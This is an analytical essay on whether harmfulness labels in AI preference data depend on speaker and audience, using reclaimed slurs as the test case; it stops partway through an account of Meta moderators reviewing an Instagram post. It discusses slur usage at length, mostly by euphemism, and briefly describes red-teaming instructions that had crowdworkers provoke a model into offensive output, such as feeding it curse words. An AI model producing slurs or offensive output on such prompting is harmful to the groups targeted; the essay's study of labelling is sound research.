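# Whether judgments of harmfulness in AI preference data depend on speaker and audience: the case of reclaimed slurs

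## What a harmfulness label is, and what it could be relative to

Developers train AI language models partly on judgments about which outputs are harmful. A harmfulness label is a judgment that a text is harmful, or more harmful than another text. The people who make these judgments, called annotators, usually see little besides the text, which is sometimes not enough to judge it by. For example, a gay man might greet a table of gay friends at a café with "What are you queers doing here?" If a stranger said the same thing to them, it would be an insult and perhaps a threat. An annotator who sees only the sentence has to give it a single label, which will be wrong about one of the speakers, and a score halfway between "harmful" and "harmless" would be wrong about both.

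"Queer" has become an ordinary word in many places, but the n-word, the f-word and the b-word raise the same difficulty with more at stake. A slur is a word that conventionally disparages people for belonging to a group. Reclamation is the non-derogatory use of a slur, typically by members of the group it targets. Those members are the in-group, and everyone else is the out-group. Membership depends on the word, so a straight Black woman is in the in-group for the n-word and the out-group for the f-word. Few theorists doubt that reclamation happens, though they disagree about how it works. An annotator who marks the friend's greeting as harmful has produced a false positive, which is a harmless text labeled harmful.

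Text can also be wrongly labeled harmful because of its dialect. African American English (AAE), which some researchers call African American Language, is a variety of English common among African Americans, though not limited to them. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) points out that people who do not speak AAE often hear it as obscene or offensive. A reader can therefore misjudge an AAE sentence that contains no slur.

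### From two replies to a reward

Most of these labels reach a model through preference data, which are records of which of two or more outputs a judge preferred. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to caption a photo of a gay choir on tour, and it produces two replies, "Queers on tour" and "Friends on tour". A judge reads the request and both captions and picks the better one or, in safety work, the less harmful one. The developer collects many thousands of such choices and uses them to train a second model, called a reward model, which takes a prompt and a reply and returns a numerical score that is high for replies the judges would have approved. Under the usual Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between two scores predicts how often judges prefer one reply to the other. The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its replies score higher. Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot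 directly on the judges' choices.

Anthropic published an early dataset of this kind in 2022, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022). US crowdworkers chatted with a model and saw two possible replies at every turn. Workers on the helpfulness task picked the more helpful and honest reply. Workers on the harmlessness task tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour, an exercise called red-teaming, and picked the *more* harmful reply, which made the conversation more harmful as it went on. The core of the dataset contains 44,000 comparisons from the helpfulness task and 42,000 from red-teaming.

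The researchers titled the red-teaming instructions "Make an AI Assistant Say Bad Things" and asked for obnoxious, offensive and harmful output. They did not define harm, because they wanted workers to use their own intuitions and hoped that variety and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for lighter checking. In later tips to a select group, they suggested giving the model a list of curse words and asking what comes next, and treating factual inaccuracy as a harm. Workers could mark how strongly they preferred a reply, but the researchers dropped the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. If a worker was torn over a reclaimed slur, their judgment was therefore either dropped or counted as much as a confident worker's.

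Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited the resulting dataset in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*. Some workers had taken harmful conversation to mean talk about farts or alphabet soup, and others had taken it to mean talk about bestiality and violent crime. Slurs, including the n-word, stood out in the vocabulary of the harmlessness half, so a model could learn a good deal about slurs from it. The auditors also read a sample of the replies that workers had chosen as less harmful, and judged 43.7% of them harmful. Workers had chosen these because the alternative was worse. As Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a "chosen" answer is only better than the alternatives shown. A preference label is therefore a comparison, and does not establish that the chosen text is harmless.

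### What the record holds

From here on, "context" means the facts outside the text that bear on the judgment, chiefly the speaker, audience, setting and purpose. The published data include very little of it. Anthropic describes each preference record as two texts, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". The company also released a separate file of red-teaming conversations, which has more fields.

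| Fact | Preference records | Red-teaming file |
|---|---|---|
| Words of the conversation | Yes | Yes |
| Verdict | Which text won | The red-teamer's rating of their own success, plus a reward model's harmlessness score |
| Identity of the person typing | No | An arbitrary number and the hiring platform |
| Groups that person belongs to | Only if the conversation mentions them | Only if the conversation mentions them |
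| Audience for the model's words | Only if the conversation mentions it | Only if the conversation mentions it |
| Setting and purpose | Only if the conversation mentions them | A short description of the attack, and topic tags for some conversations |
| Groups the judge belongs to | No | No |

The last row matters because Anthropic did ask workers about their demographics. Of 115 general workers who answered a survey, 94 were white and 10 were Black; 5 were gay or lesbian and 14 were bisexual. But the survey was anonymous, so no one can match answers to labels to check, for example, whether the Black workers judged the n-word differently from the white ones.

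In the speaker's row, it can also be unclear who the speaker is. In one sense it is always the model, because the judge is assessing the model's reply. But many replies are drafts for someone else to use. The choir caption will appear under the singer's name to the singer's followers, and the judge doesn't know who the singer or the followers are.

### Written rules and AI judges

Developers have since written down more of what they mean by harm and have handed much of the judging to AI models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, includes instructions for human labellers to decide hard cases by judging which output is more likely to harm an end user, meaning the people the task affects most in the real world. This test involves an audience, but the labeller has to imagine who is in it. In the method of *Constitutional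 AI* (2022), a language model replaces crowdworkers in judging harmlessness, comparing replies against written principles. One template in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) has an AI judge answer yes or no to whether a reply is, among other things, offensive or discriminatory. The template has a slot labelled "context" and a slot for the reply, but no question about who is speaking or who will read the reply.

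Newer schemes are far more detailed. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) turned the constitution that Anthropic publishes for Claude into 329 rubric items, which AI judges can score one by one. A weighted sum of the scores serves as the reward. The researchers accept that a judge cannot assess some behaviours, such as discrimination, from a single reply. For discrimination, the judge also sees fresh replies to a version of the prompt without the user's demographic details, and scores whether the substance changes. Reclaimed slurs pose a similar problem, since the deciding fact lies outside the reply, but this remedy could give the wrong result for them. A model that echoes the word to an in-group user and avoids it with others is changing its behaviour because of demographic details, which is what the test is designed to detect.

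Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, come closer to recording context. In their method, a language model assigns each prompt one of ten topics and notes whether it has a fictional, historical or educational framing and whether it asks for a method or explicit steps. Eight hand-written rules turn these entries, and a few about the reply, into a verdict that anyone can recompute. No entry records the speaker's group or the audience. Suppose a user asks for help with the café greeting and the model classifies the request as "hate and harassment". If the user says it is for a short story, the rules count a full answer as helpful. If the user mentions no story and asks for no method or steps, no rule covers either a full answer or a refusal, so a pair of those two replies yields no training label.

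AI models now help label test sets as well as training data. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark, used three AI models for the first verdicts and had human reviewers check samples against a written policy rather than decide freely what was harmful. The labels in *BabelSafe* (2026) come from agreement among five AI models, and human annotators matched them 81.6% of the time on average. According to Lambert, it is unknown how much of the preference data behind the latest commercial models comes from people and how much from AI. In these examples, the judges and rules have changed much more than the facts included about speaker and audience.

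### Three claims that "relative" can make

People who say that harmfulness is relative may be making any of three claims, and the café example directly supports only one of them.

That one is *context dependence*: the verdict changes with the context but is settled once the context is known. In notation, harm takes four inputs instead of one:

harm(text, speaker, audience, setting)

Setting here includes the purpose of the exchange. The café greeting is harmless when the gay friend says it, but harmful when the stranger says it and everything else stays the same. This dependence on the speaker does not make the judgment subjective. Whether 500 milligrams of a drug is a safe dose also depends on who takes it, including how much they weigh, but there is still a right answer for each patient.

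*Judge dependence* is the claim that judges given the same text and the same context reach different verdicts. One person might find the friend's greeting harmless, while another holds that the word is harmful no matter who says it. We would need a fifth input, the judge, to describe this.

The remaining claim, *community relativism*, is that there is no correct verdict beyond a community's standards. It is easy to confuse with context dependence because local conventions are part of the context. Whether a group of friends uses a word affectionately, for example, is a fact about the group that a newcomer can get wrong. Community relativism goes further, as shown by a workplace where everyone uses a slur casually and the few people it targets have learned to keep quiet. The word is harmless by that workplace's standards, and for a relativist that settles the question. An opponent would reply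 that the targets are worse off whatever the local standard is.

Context dependence implies neither of the other claims. Suppose that every judge who knew the speaker, audience and setting gave the same verdict, and that the verdict was correct because it tracked whether the words demeaned the people who heard them. The verdict would still differ between the friend and the stranger, so context dependence would hold while the other two claims were false. The other claims don't imply context dependence either. A community that bans a word outright has a standard that ignores context, and if one judge always objects to a word and another never does, they disagree even though neither cares who spoke.

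Missing context can look like judge dependence. If ten annotators see the café sentence without context, six might picture a stranger speaking and answer "harmful", while four picture a friend and answer "harmless". The majority label would be "harmful", but only 21 of the 45 possible pairs of annotators would agree, roughly what coin tosses would produce. Yet all ten might agree if someone told them who was speaking.

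The standard measure of such disagreement is inter-annotator agreement, the extent to which annotators agree beyond chance. One version, kappa, subtracts the agreement rate expected by chance from the observed rate, then divides the result by one minus the chance rate, so that 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance. Alpha is a related statistic on which 1 and 0 mean the same things. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed on about 63% of a sample of comparisons. With two options and a chance rate of one half, that would be a kappa of about 0.26. A review cited in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that most major papers on training from human feedback don't report agreement statistics in their methods sections.

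Low agreement among raters can have several causes. Some of the disagreement is probably real judge dependence. In *PluriHarms* (2026), raters' demographic and psychological traits helped predict how harmful they found a prompt, alongside features of the prompt itself, but this counts as judge dependence only to the extent that the raters pictured the same situation. Some of the disagreement is noise. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters in an analysis that drew on the PluriHarms data, and the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistent answers are weak evidence that raters' values differ. Where judges differ consistently, one may know more than another. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, cites the view that often only people in the relevant position can foresee how a decision will harm them, which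 would give an in-group annotator's verdict on a slur extra weight as evidence.

Coyne also shows why a developer has to decide which claim a label is meant to express. An annotator's verdict can extend the designers' judgment to new cases, provide evidence of a fact or of what a community believes, or carry authority because the annotators represent the public. If the target is a fact or the designers' view, disagreement signals error, and high agreement is a sensible goal. If the target is a community's standards, disagreement is part of what the developer set out to measure, and Coyne recommends keeping the proportion of annotators on each side instead of a yes or no. For the café sentence, though, recording a six-to-four split would still leave out the speaker.

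## Why a slur can insult from one speaker and not from another

Recording who the speaker is would help a labeller only if the labeller knew which facts about the speaker to look for. Membership of the targeted group is the obvious one, but linguists and philosophers who study reclamation disagree about whether membership itself matters or is only a good clue to something else that does. They have written most about the n-word, so this section starts with its everyday use.

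### How speakers of AAE use the n-word

In 1998 the linguist Arthur Spears wrote about expressions in African American English that outsiders tend to hear as obscene. According to a passage quoted in Jones and Hall's *Grammatical Reanalysis and the multiple N-words in African American English* (2019), such speech was so common around him that he could collect examples from his front stoop. Jones and Hall add that obscenity is relative, and that people often misjudge one variety of English by the norms of another.

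In *A View of the 'N-Word' from Sociolinguistics*, an article for general readers in Diverse: Issues In Higher Education, Spears argues that there are two n-words with separate but related histories. The one ending in -er is mainly a term of abuse for people of African descent. The one ending in -a can be an insult, an endearment or, in many African American neighbourhoods, just the usual word for a man. Spears considers this second word, like the b-word, neutral in itself, and compares it to "Republican", which is an insult from some people and praise from others. The two n-words can sound alike, especially in the South, so pronunciation doesn't always show which one a speaker means.

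The in-group use dates from slavery. *Slur Reclamation* (Jusińska, 2021) summarises a history by Rahman (2012), which traces the word to Spanish and Portuguese slave traders. White English speakers first used it as a fairly neutral term, and it became a slur in the nineteenth century, as the abolition movement and the number of free African Americans grew. Enslaved people gave it their own meaning, using it for themselves and others who were struggling to survive. Later meanings, such as solidarity and the defiant self-pride of hip-hop, built on that one. A linguist writing for the University of Calgary (2017) finds the survivor meaning in "Holy Grail", where Jay-Z uses the word to tell himself that he is still alive.

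Jones and Hall, who both grew up in AAE-speaking communities, collected examples from streets, barbershops, films and social media. They count twelve n-words, one of which is the slur. In one use, "a" plus the -a form means "I". The verb can show this, as in the tweet "a n-word haven't ate all day", where "haven't" agrees with "I" and not with "he". When used to address someone, the word on its own puts the speaker level with or above the listener, while a slurred pronunciation of "my" before it shows deference, a little like "vous" in French. Placed before a name, "my" plus the word introduces a friend, and "this" plus the word introduces someone the speaker is fed up with. People also use the -a form to refer to white celebrities, women, dogs and a wasp.

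The sounds of related words support the idea that the slur is separate from the -a form. A noun that adds "-ism" to the -a form has no "r" in it, but an adjective that adds "-ish" to the slur does. Jones and Hall did not assemble a systematic corpus, so their evidence doesn't show how common each use is, and they warn against assuming that all AAE speakers talk this way. But it does show that an outsider who treats every instance as the slur will misread much ordinary conversation. They give the example of the American football player Colin Kaepernick, whom the league fined $11,025 in 2014 for saying the word to an opponent, Lamarr Houston. Houston said he had not felt insulted and called it a "cultural thing".

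### Objections from African Americans

Many African Americans object to the word in any form. The campaigner H. Lewis Smith, whom Jones and Hall quote and disagree with, wrote that replacing "er" with "a" "changes nothing other than the pronunciation". The writer Jabari Asim argued in 2007 that Black people who embrace such language chain themselves to white delusions about them. The legal scholar Randall Kennedy replied to this kind of criticism that self-hatred is an unlikely motive for the many assertive, politically progressive African Americans who use the word, and that they see themselves as defying racism. *Social Identity, Indexicality, and the Appropriation of Slurs* (Ritchie, 2017) sets out both Asim's and Kennedy's positions. *Reclamation* (Popa-Wyatt, 2020) describes other critics, who think that the stigma survives in friendly uses, or that those uses make white onlookers more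 comfortable with the word.

In experiments published in 2013, psychologists led by Adam Galinsky tested part of the case for reclamation. People who applied a slur to themselves felt more powerful afterwards. Observers also saw them and their group as more powerful, and saw the word as less negative. These results concern how people perceive the word, and they favour Kennedy's side. They don't show whether a speaker has absorbed the contempt behind it, which is Asim's worry.

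Cepollaro (2021), in *The Moral Status of the Reclamation of Slurs*, considers the objection that reclaiming a slur repeats the original mistake in reverse. A homophobic slur treats being gay as a reason for contempt, and a reclaimed use may treat it as a reason for admiration. Cepollaro answers that a temporary imbalance can be a fair way to correct an existing injustice, as with affirmative action.

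Someone can oppose all uses of the word and still care who says it. One Black reader who wrote in to attack Spears's article insisted that neither n-word is ever neutral. But he also said he would fight a white person who called him the n-word, while he would talk to a Black person about why the word is self-destructive. He thinks the two speakers do different kinds of harm, and a yes-or-no label for harmfulness would not record that difference.

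### Four explanations

Jeshion (2020) holds that a reclaimed slur gains a second meaning. Some members of the targeted group begin to use the word in a new way, others imitate them, and the new use becomes a convention that may exist alongside the old one. Jeshion distinguishes two main forms. In *pride reclamation*, as with "queer", people use the word while openly expressing pride in the group, and they present it to everyone as a suitable name for the group. In *insular reclamation*, as with the n-word, people use the word to express camaraderie in the face of oppression, and they do not offer it to outsiders as a name. Outsiders may therefore end up using "queer" politely, but they still cannot use the n-word that way.

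The history of "queer" fits this division only loosely. Jeshion describes pride reclamation as sincere and not ironic, but the activists who handed out a flyer at New York's 1990 Pride march called the word "a sly and ironic weapon". They were angry and did not want a polite synonym for "gay". Jusińska points out that the wider public adopted the word but dropped its radical meaning. Outsiders had gained permission to use the word, but in a milder sense than the one the activists had reclaimed.

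Bianchi (2014) explains in-group uses of a slur without giving the word a new meaning. In one of her examples, Al, who is gay, tells his gay friend Bob that he is sure Tom, a new colleague, is an f-word. Al is asserting that Tom is gay, but he is also echoing the idea that gay people deserve contempt in a way that shows he rejects it, much as someone standing in the rain might say "Lovely weather" to mock a sunny forecast. This works only if listeners can tell that Al rejects the idea, and his being gay is strong evidence that he does. A straight speaker might have the same attitude but be unable to make it obvious, particularly to anyone who overhears. Bianchi therefore expects outsiders who try this to fail in most settings, but allows that some can succeed in carefully controlled ones.

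Echoing is a good explanation of a knowing joke but a poor one of the pronoun that Jones and Hall describe, because someone who uses that pronoun to complain of not having eaten all day is probably not mocking a racist. Bianchi accepts that long use can change a word's meaning, as it did with "gay". Jusińska combines echoing and change of meaning in one account, in which members of the group first echo the insult, then start to identify with the defiant use, and may eventually establish a new meaning as others copy them.

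Anderson and Lepore (2013) argue that slurs are prohibited words, and that saying one offends people because it breaks the prohibition, not because of what the word means. On this view, outsiders who say a slur offend even when they mean it kindly. Members of the group would need an exemption, and the prohibition alone does not explain why they should have one. Cepollaro (2017), in *Let’s Not Worry about the Reclamation Worry*, makes the related point that a theory that puts no contempt in the word's meaning still has to explain why people normally associate the word with contempt, and why that association sometimes lapses.

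Anderson (2018) ties the friendly use to a *community of practice*, a group of people who develop shared ways of talking as they do something together. The regulars at a barbershop could be one. In some of these communities, the n-word is a form of address that presents people as worthy of recognition, but elsewhere calling someone the word presents them as contemptible. An outsider usually lacks the shared practice that makes the word a form of address. A Black speaker whose own circle never uses it that way might lack it too, since a group as large as African Americans contains many such communities.

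An outsider who takes part in a community may still be misunderstood elsewhere. Another reader of Spears's article, a therapist who identified as German Hungarian, had lived among African Americans for nearly 36 years. The therapist wrote that the word had slipped out during a phone assessment at a jail, in a question about what a patient's voices were saying, and that the white warden suspended the therapist for more than three months. We have only the therapist's account, but if it is accurate, the therapist had picked up one community's usage and was judged by someone who did not share it.

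### Why outsiders can't just choose the friendly meaning

Anderson and Lepore raised a problem for the view that a reclaimed slur is simply ambiguous. Anyone can use "bank" to mean either a financial institution or the side of a river. If the n-word also has two meanings, an outsider should be able to choose the friendly one.

Ritchie argues that a slur's friendly meaning includes an unspoken "we", and what "we" can refer to depends partly on which groups the speaker belongs to. A woman who says "We are less likely to contract the disease than men are" can mean that women are less likely to, but a man can't mean that with the same sentence. Similarly, a reclaimed use of the b-word would mean roughly that we women are admirable for being women. A man can't express that thought by using the word, because he isn't part of the "we".

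Cepollaro thinks the hidden word is unnecessary, because social relationships limit the meanings of ordinary ambiguous words too. The Italian "lei" can mean "she" or the formal "you". If you say "Lei gradisce del tè?" to your boss, you are offering your boss tea, but if you say it to a close friend, you are asking whether some other woman would like tea. You can't simply choose the meaning, because it also depends on whether the listener sees the relationship as formal or informal. Cepollaro argues that slurs work similarly, and that the important question is whether listeners believe the speaker rejects the bigotry.

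Belonging to the group a slur targets is one of the most reliable ways for speakers to convince listeners that they mean no insult, but it isn't always enough. Cepollaro imagines two gay men, John and Peter, who each use the f-slur to describe a friend while talking to Bob, who is close to both. John has spent his life fighting homophobia. Peter has told hardly anyone that he is gay and avoids every discussion of gay rights. Cepollaro expects Bob to accept the word from John but feel uneasy about it from Peter. This is an intuition about an invented case, and others may not share it.

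The comparison with "lei" explains well how listeners work out what a speaker means, but listeners sometimes object even when the meaning is clear. Cepollaro cites an episode of the television series *Atlanta* where a character called Zan greets a Black rapper with "my" plus the n-word, and the rapper replies, "Are you even black?" The rapper appears to have understood the greeting and to be questioning whether Zan was entitled to use it. Jeshion can say that the convention behind an insular word includes a rule about who may use it, but then that rule, rather than the second meaning itself, excludes outsiders.

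### Outsiders who reclaim a slur

A strict rule about membership would also be wrong if outsiders could reclaim slurs. Cepollaro and López de Sa (2022) argue in *Who Reclaims Slurs?* that outsiders do so in special circumstances, and that the usual definition of reclamation as something the targeted group does is only an approximation.

Some apparent examples of outsiders using a slur without insult are weaker than others. Kennedy thinks that a white person can be close enough to a Black friend to use the n-word within that friendship. Spears reports hearing from educators across the United States that young people of all ethnicities use the -a form of the word for one another. In both cases, outsiders borrow a use that Black speakers had already established. Popa-Wyatt treats this kind of banter as an extension of reclamation and argues that outsiders lack the standing to start reclamation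 themselves. The educators' reports also show only that young people say the word, not that everyone who hears it accepts it.

A harder case comes from Brazilian football. Rival supporters insulted fans of the club Flamengo with "favelado", a slur for people who live in slums, and the fans adopted it as a term of solidarity. Ritchie regards this as close to ordinary in-group reclamation, because the rivals aimed the word at the fans. But presumably many of the fans did not live in slums, so they shared the experience of being insulted with the word rather than membership in the group it names.

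Bianchi and Cepollaro can explain these cases fairly easily, because they treat the speaker's group mainly as evidence of the speaker's attitude, and other evidence can replace it. Ritchie has to add that trusted outsiders can gain "insider" status and so become part of the "we". Cepollaro objects that if trust can do this, it could also explain the in-group uses, and the hidden "we" would be redundant. Cepollaro also notes that a scholar can talk about "queer studies" without including herself in any "we". Ritchie had already set "queer" aside because anyone can use it with its new meaning. Anderson and Lepore could extend the exemption to some outsiders, but the prohibition alone doesn't determine which ones.

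### Quotation, and words that only sound like slurs

Almost all of the speakers so far have *used* a slur, which means they applied it to someone. A person can also *mention* a slur by talking about the word itself, as a dictionary does, or as a witness does when reporting what an attacker shouted. Most theorists think that quotation marks can remove a slur's derogatory force. Anderson and Lepore disagree, because they think even a quoted slur breaks the prohibition. Cepollaro and Zeman, in their *Editors’ Introduction* (2020) to a journal issue on slurs, distinguish whether a mentioned slur still derogates from whether the speaker has a good enough reason to mention it. Research, activism against bigotry and testimony in court might all be good reasons.

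Scholars also disagree about printing slurs in their own work. Ritchie reports that the philosopher Elisabeth Camp defends printing them in full because readers need to feel their force to understand it. Another philosopher, Renée Bolinger, thinks choosing to print one can suggest insensitivity, or even pleasure in saying something shocking.

In *Inflammatory Language* (2025), Stojnić and Lepore discuss cases where nobody used or mentioned a slur. In 2020, a professor at the University of Southern California was lecturing on filler words such as "um" and gave a Mandarin example that sounds like the n-word. Some students were outraged and said it caused them pain. Stojnić and Lepore conclude that the offence comes from associations with particular sounds and spellings. If it came from the slur's meaning, or from a ban on the word, a different word with a different meaning should not have caused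 it.

Jeshion (2025), in *Slurs, Inflammatory Language, and the Specificity Problem*, replies that they assume one mechanism must explain everything. She separates *derogation*, something a speaker does to a target, from *offence*, how people respond. In her example, two homophobes call a man the f-word, knowing he barely understands English. Nobody else is present, and he will never meet anyone who could explain it. Nobody is offended or ever will be, but they have still derogated him. The Mandarin lecture is the opposite case, with offence but no derogation. Jeshion attributes derogation to the slur's meaning, which expresses contempt, and offence to a mixture of causes, including taboo, stereotypes and the history of oppression. Davis and McCready (2020), in *The Instability of Slurs*, draw a similar distinction, tracing offence to what the word brings to a listener's mind and derogation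 to what the listener infers about the speaker's attitude.

Jeshion's reply seems right about the lecture, since there is no reason to expect every bad reaction to a sound to have the same cause. But a theory with several mechanisms is harder to refute, and Jeshion does not fully explain when it is legitimate to add another. For preference data, the distinction shows that the label is ambiguous. An annotator who marks a text as harmful might mean that the speaker demeaned someone or that a reader would be upset, and one can be true without the other.

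The same exchange bears on how far a labeller should trust friendly wording. Stojnić and Lepore argue that a slur need not express contempt, because someone can use one for a group and then sensibly add that they love the group and think its members are wonderful. To Jeshion, the addition sounds incoherent, like an attempt to cover up what the speaker has just done. In her view, contempt means looking down on people. It doesn't require any particular feeling, and people can have it while praising a group or without realising it. If she is right, a speaker's assurance that they meant no harm is weak evidence about their attitude.

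### What a labeller would need to know

Each explanation makes a different fact decisive, and on each of them the speaker's group alone could lead a labeller to the wrong verdict.

| Explanation | What the labeller must know | Who could be misjudged by group alone |
|---|---|---|
| Second meaning (Jeshion) | Convention: what the word now means, and who may use it in each sense | A straight lecturer who teaches queer studies |
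| Hidden "we" (Ritchie) | Group membership, or acceptance as an insider | A white friend whom a Black speaker has come to trust |
| Echo (Bianchi) | Attitude: whether the speaker rejects the insult, and whether listeners can tell | A straight speaker whose listeners all know where he stands |
| Credibility (Cepollaro) | Relationship and track record: whether these listeners believe the speaker | Peter, who is gay but whose use of the f-word makes Bob uneasy |
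| Prohibition (Anderson and Lepore) | The rule in force, and whom it exempts | A Black speaker somewhere that bans the word for everyone |
| Community of practice (Anderson) | Relationship: whether speaker and listener share the friendly use | A Black speaker whose listener knows the word only as an insult |

The speaker's group membership is still the most useful single fact, because it is evidence for most of the other relevant facts. But it doesn't establish which meaning a member intends. Ritchie notes, for example, that a woman can use the b-word as a plain insult to another woman.

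Spears's article discusses the trial of Nicholas Minucci, a white 19-year-old who greeted a Black man with one of the n-words and then fractured the man's skull with a baseball bat. A key issue was whether the word showed that this was a hate crime. Spears, who had been an expert witness in other cases about the n-word, lists what he had needed to find out in them: how the accused person's friends talked, the context of the remark, what everyone did and in what order, their races and ages, and the accused's personal history. A court can call witnesses to establish these facts, but an annotator with one line of text has to guess at all of them, and a note of the speaker's race would fill in only one.

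## How the audience changes the judgement

Spears's list is mostly about the people directly involved in a dispute. A labeller could know all of that and might still need to know who else was listening. The gay man in the café could greet the same friends with the same affection, but the greeting may hurt a waiter standing behind him who was once attacked by two men shouting "queer".

### Who counts as a hearer

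The sociologist Erving Goffman argued in a 1979 essay, "Footing", that the word "hearer" covers several roles. Some hearers are part of the conversation, whether or not the speaker is addressing them, while others are bystanders, who can hear it but are not part of it. In 1984 the linguist Allan Bell used similar roles in his theory of *audience design*. Bell argued that speakers adjust their style to their hearers, most of all to the person they are addressing. His evidence included New Zealand newsreaders who worked for two radio stations and pronounced the "t" in words like "better" differently for each station's listeners.

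| Role | Speaker knows they are there | Part of the conversation | Addressed | In the café |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addressee | Yes | Yes | Yes | The friends he greets |
| Auditor | Yes | Yes | No | A friend's straight sister, sitting with them |
| Overhearer | Yes | No | No | The waiter |
| Eavesdropper | No | No | No | A customer listening from behind a partition |

The addressees take the greeting as friendly because of what they know about the speaker. An overhearer without that knowledge may mistake his attitude. The word may also hurt an overhearer who understands that he meant it kindly.

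Hearers can also miss an insult. Liu (2021), in *The Derogatory Force and the Offensiveness of Slurs*, gives the example of "Monday", a covert slur for African Americans in Boston slang. A Black customer who overheard it might not realise it was an insult, like the man in Jeshion's example who barely understands English.

### Experiments with speakers and hearers

In *Out of bounds*, O'Dea, Miller and colleagues (2015) kept the speaker's race fixed and varied the speaker's relationship to the hearer. White participants judged situations in which a white person used one of two forms of the n-word to a Black person. They found the word less offensive between friends than between strangers, and the -a form less offensive than the -er form. A second study replicated both results and found that ratings also varied with participants' own beliefs about expressing prejudice, so the judgments depended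 partly on the context and partly on the judge. But every participant was white, and a white onlooker's belief that two friends are only joking doesn't establish that the Black friend agrees.

O'Dea and Donald Saucier later studied the reverse case, a Black speaker addressing a white hearer, in *Perceptions of Racial Slurs Used by Black Individuals Toward White Individuals* (2020). According to PsyPost (2020), the 211 Black participants saw the -a form as friendlier and less derogatory than either a general insult or an insult for white people, and the white participants gave similar answers. White participants still thought "buddy" was friendlier. The slur has no history of being used to demean white people, so these results can't show how a Black hearer would feel about it.

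*Taming Uncivil Discourse* (Gibson, Epstein and Magarian, 2020) studied reactions to The Slants, an Asian American rock band that Simon Tam named to reclaim an insult about Asian people's eyes. The US trademark office refused to register the name, which it considered disparaging, but the Supreme Court ruled in Tam's favour in 2017. Before the ruling, the researchers surveyed a national sample and a separate sample of Americans of East Asian descent. They told some people, chosen at random, that the band's members were all Asian and others that none were. People who thought the band wanted to reclaim the word judged it less insulting, which fits the view that a speaker's group matters as evidence of motive. However, the researchers could not randomly assign the motive people saw in the name, and people who didn't mind the name may have been readier to assume a good motive.

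### One message in three settings

Speakers online often can't see who is in their audience, as they could in a café. In a 2011 study of Twitter users, Alice Marwick and danah boyd wrote about *context collapse*, in which a platform merges audiences that a person would normally keep apart, such as friends, relatives and employers. The philosophers Alba Moreno Zurita and Eduardo Pérez-Navarro make a related distinction between *controlled* contexts, in which speakers know their audience well enough to predict how it will take their words, and *uncontrolled* contexts, in which they don't. Zeman (2025) discusses this distinction at length in *The harms of non-derogatory uses of slurs and the Potential Normalization Argument*.

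Suppose Luis, who is gay, is planning a party and writes to a group chat of five gay friends, "Which of you f-words is bringing the ice?" They have used the word with one another for years, so they have excellent evidence of what he means. If the message hurts anyone, it will be one of the five, perhaps someone who has always disliked the word and never said so. Anyone who picks up the habit from Luis is also gay and will probably use the word in the same chat.

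Luis then posts the same question, with the same attitude, on his public account, still addressing his five friends. His profile and earlier posts show that he is gay, but a colleague who scrolls past may not look at them. The post might now hurt a gay teenager whose classmates taunt him with the word, even if he has read Luis's whole profile. Copying also becomes a greater risk, because a straight cousin may conclude that this is how to joke with gay people.

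Finally, someone takes a screenshot, crops out Luis's name and picture, and sends it to a forum of strangers. The strangers have eight words and no evidence of intent, so they have to imagine the speaker, and many will imagine a homophobe. Gay readers may feel threatened, even though Luis was only asking his friends for ice. Readers who copy the phrase may not know that it began as in-group banter. The judgement also has to cover whoever forwarded the screenshot. If they did it to ridicule gay men, they acted with hostility even though the original message was friendly. If they were asking whether the word is acceptable, they only mentioned the word.

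On Jeshion's distinction between derogation and offence, Luis derogated nobody in the chat, and the screenshot cannot change that, however many strangers take offence later. The linguist Keith Allan, by contrast, argues in *Contextual determinants on the meaning of the N word* (2016) that a slur is an effect that an expression has in a context, which includes the situation in which people receive it. On his view, Luis's question could be harmless in the chat and a slur on the forum. Jeshion and Allan could agree on every fact about Luis and his readers and still mean different things by "slur".

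A labelling scheme has to make the same choice between judging what the author did and judging how the text is likely to affect its readers. The two judgements are most likely to differ for the public post, since Luis means no harm but can foresee that some readers will be upset. An annotator who sees only the sentence knows as little as the strangers on the forum, even if the system will use the label to judge messages in private chats.

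### Drag queens and white nationalists

Some communities value language that outsiders could take for real rudeness. Drag queens, for instance, "read" one another, trading elaborate insults backstage. *The use of ‘reading’ as an interactional practice of mock impoliteness* finds that insiders value these exchanges because they help people build "a thick skin" for a hostile world.

In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) ran tweets from prominent American drag queens through Perspective, an automated tool from Google's sister company Jigsaw that scores how "toxic" a text is. A significant number of the drag queens' accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. When the researchers read the tweets, they found cases where Perspective had missed the different meaning a conventionally offensive word had in LGBTQ speech.

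The drag queens' tweets were public, and some followers may have disliked the language, so the comparison doesn't establish that the tweets were harmless to everyone who saw them. But a white nationalist can use polite words to argue for excluding people, so a tool that relies heavily on vocabulary will tend to wrongly rank the drag queens as more harmful than the white nationalists. A platform that used those scores to remove posts would silence some of the people that hate speech rules are meant to protect.

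### The Arabic words case

Human moderators can make the same mistake even when the author explains the purpose of a post. The Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) concerns an Instagram account about queer life in Arab culture. The Board independently reviews decisions by Meta, which owns Instagram. In November 2021 the account posted a series of pictures, each showing an Arabic insult for effeminate men. The caption, in Arabic and English, said that the author had been abused with one of them, did not condone the words and wanted "to reclaim [the] power of such hurtful terms".

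The post drew about 9,000 views. Within three hours, one user had reported it for nudity and another for sexual solicitation. The author told the Board that as the account grew, homophobic trolls had increasingly targeted it with mass reports. The wider audience brought in hostile readers who could use the platform's rules against the author.

Five moderators, all fluent in Arabic, reviewed the post one after another:

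1. The first left it up.
2. The second removed it as hate speech.
3. The third restored it after the author appealed.
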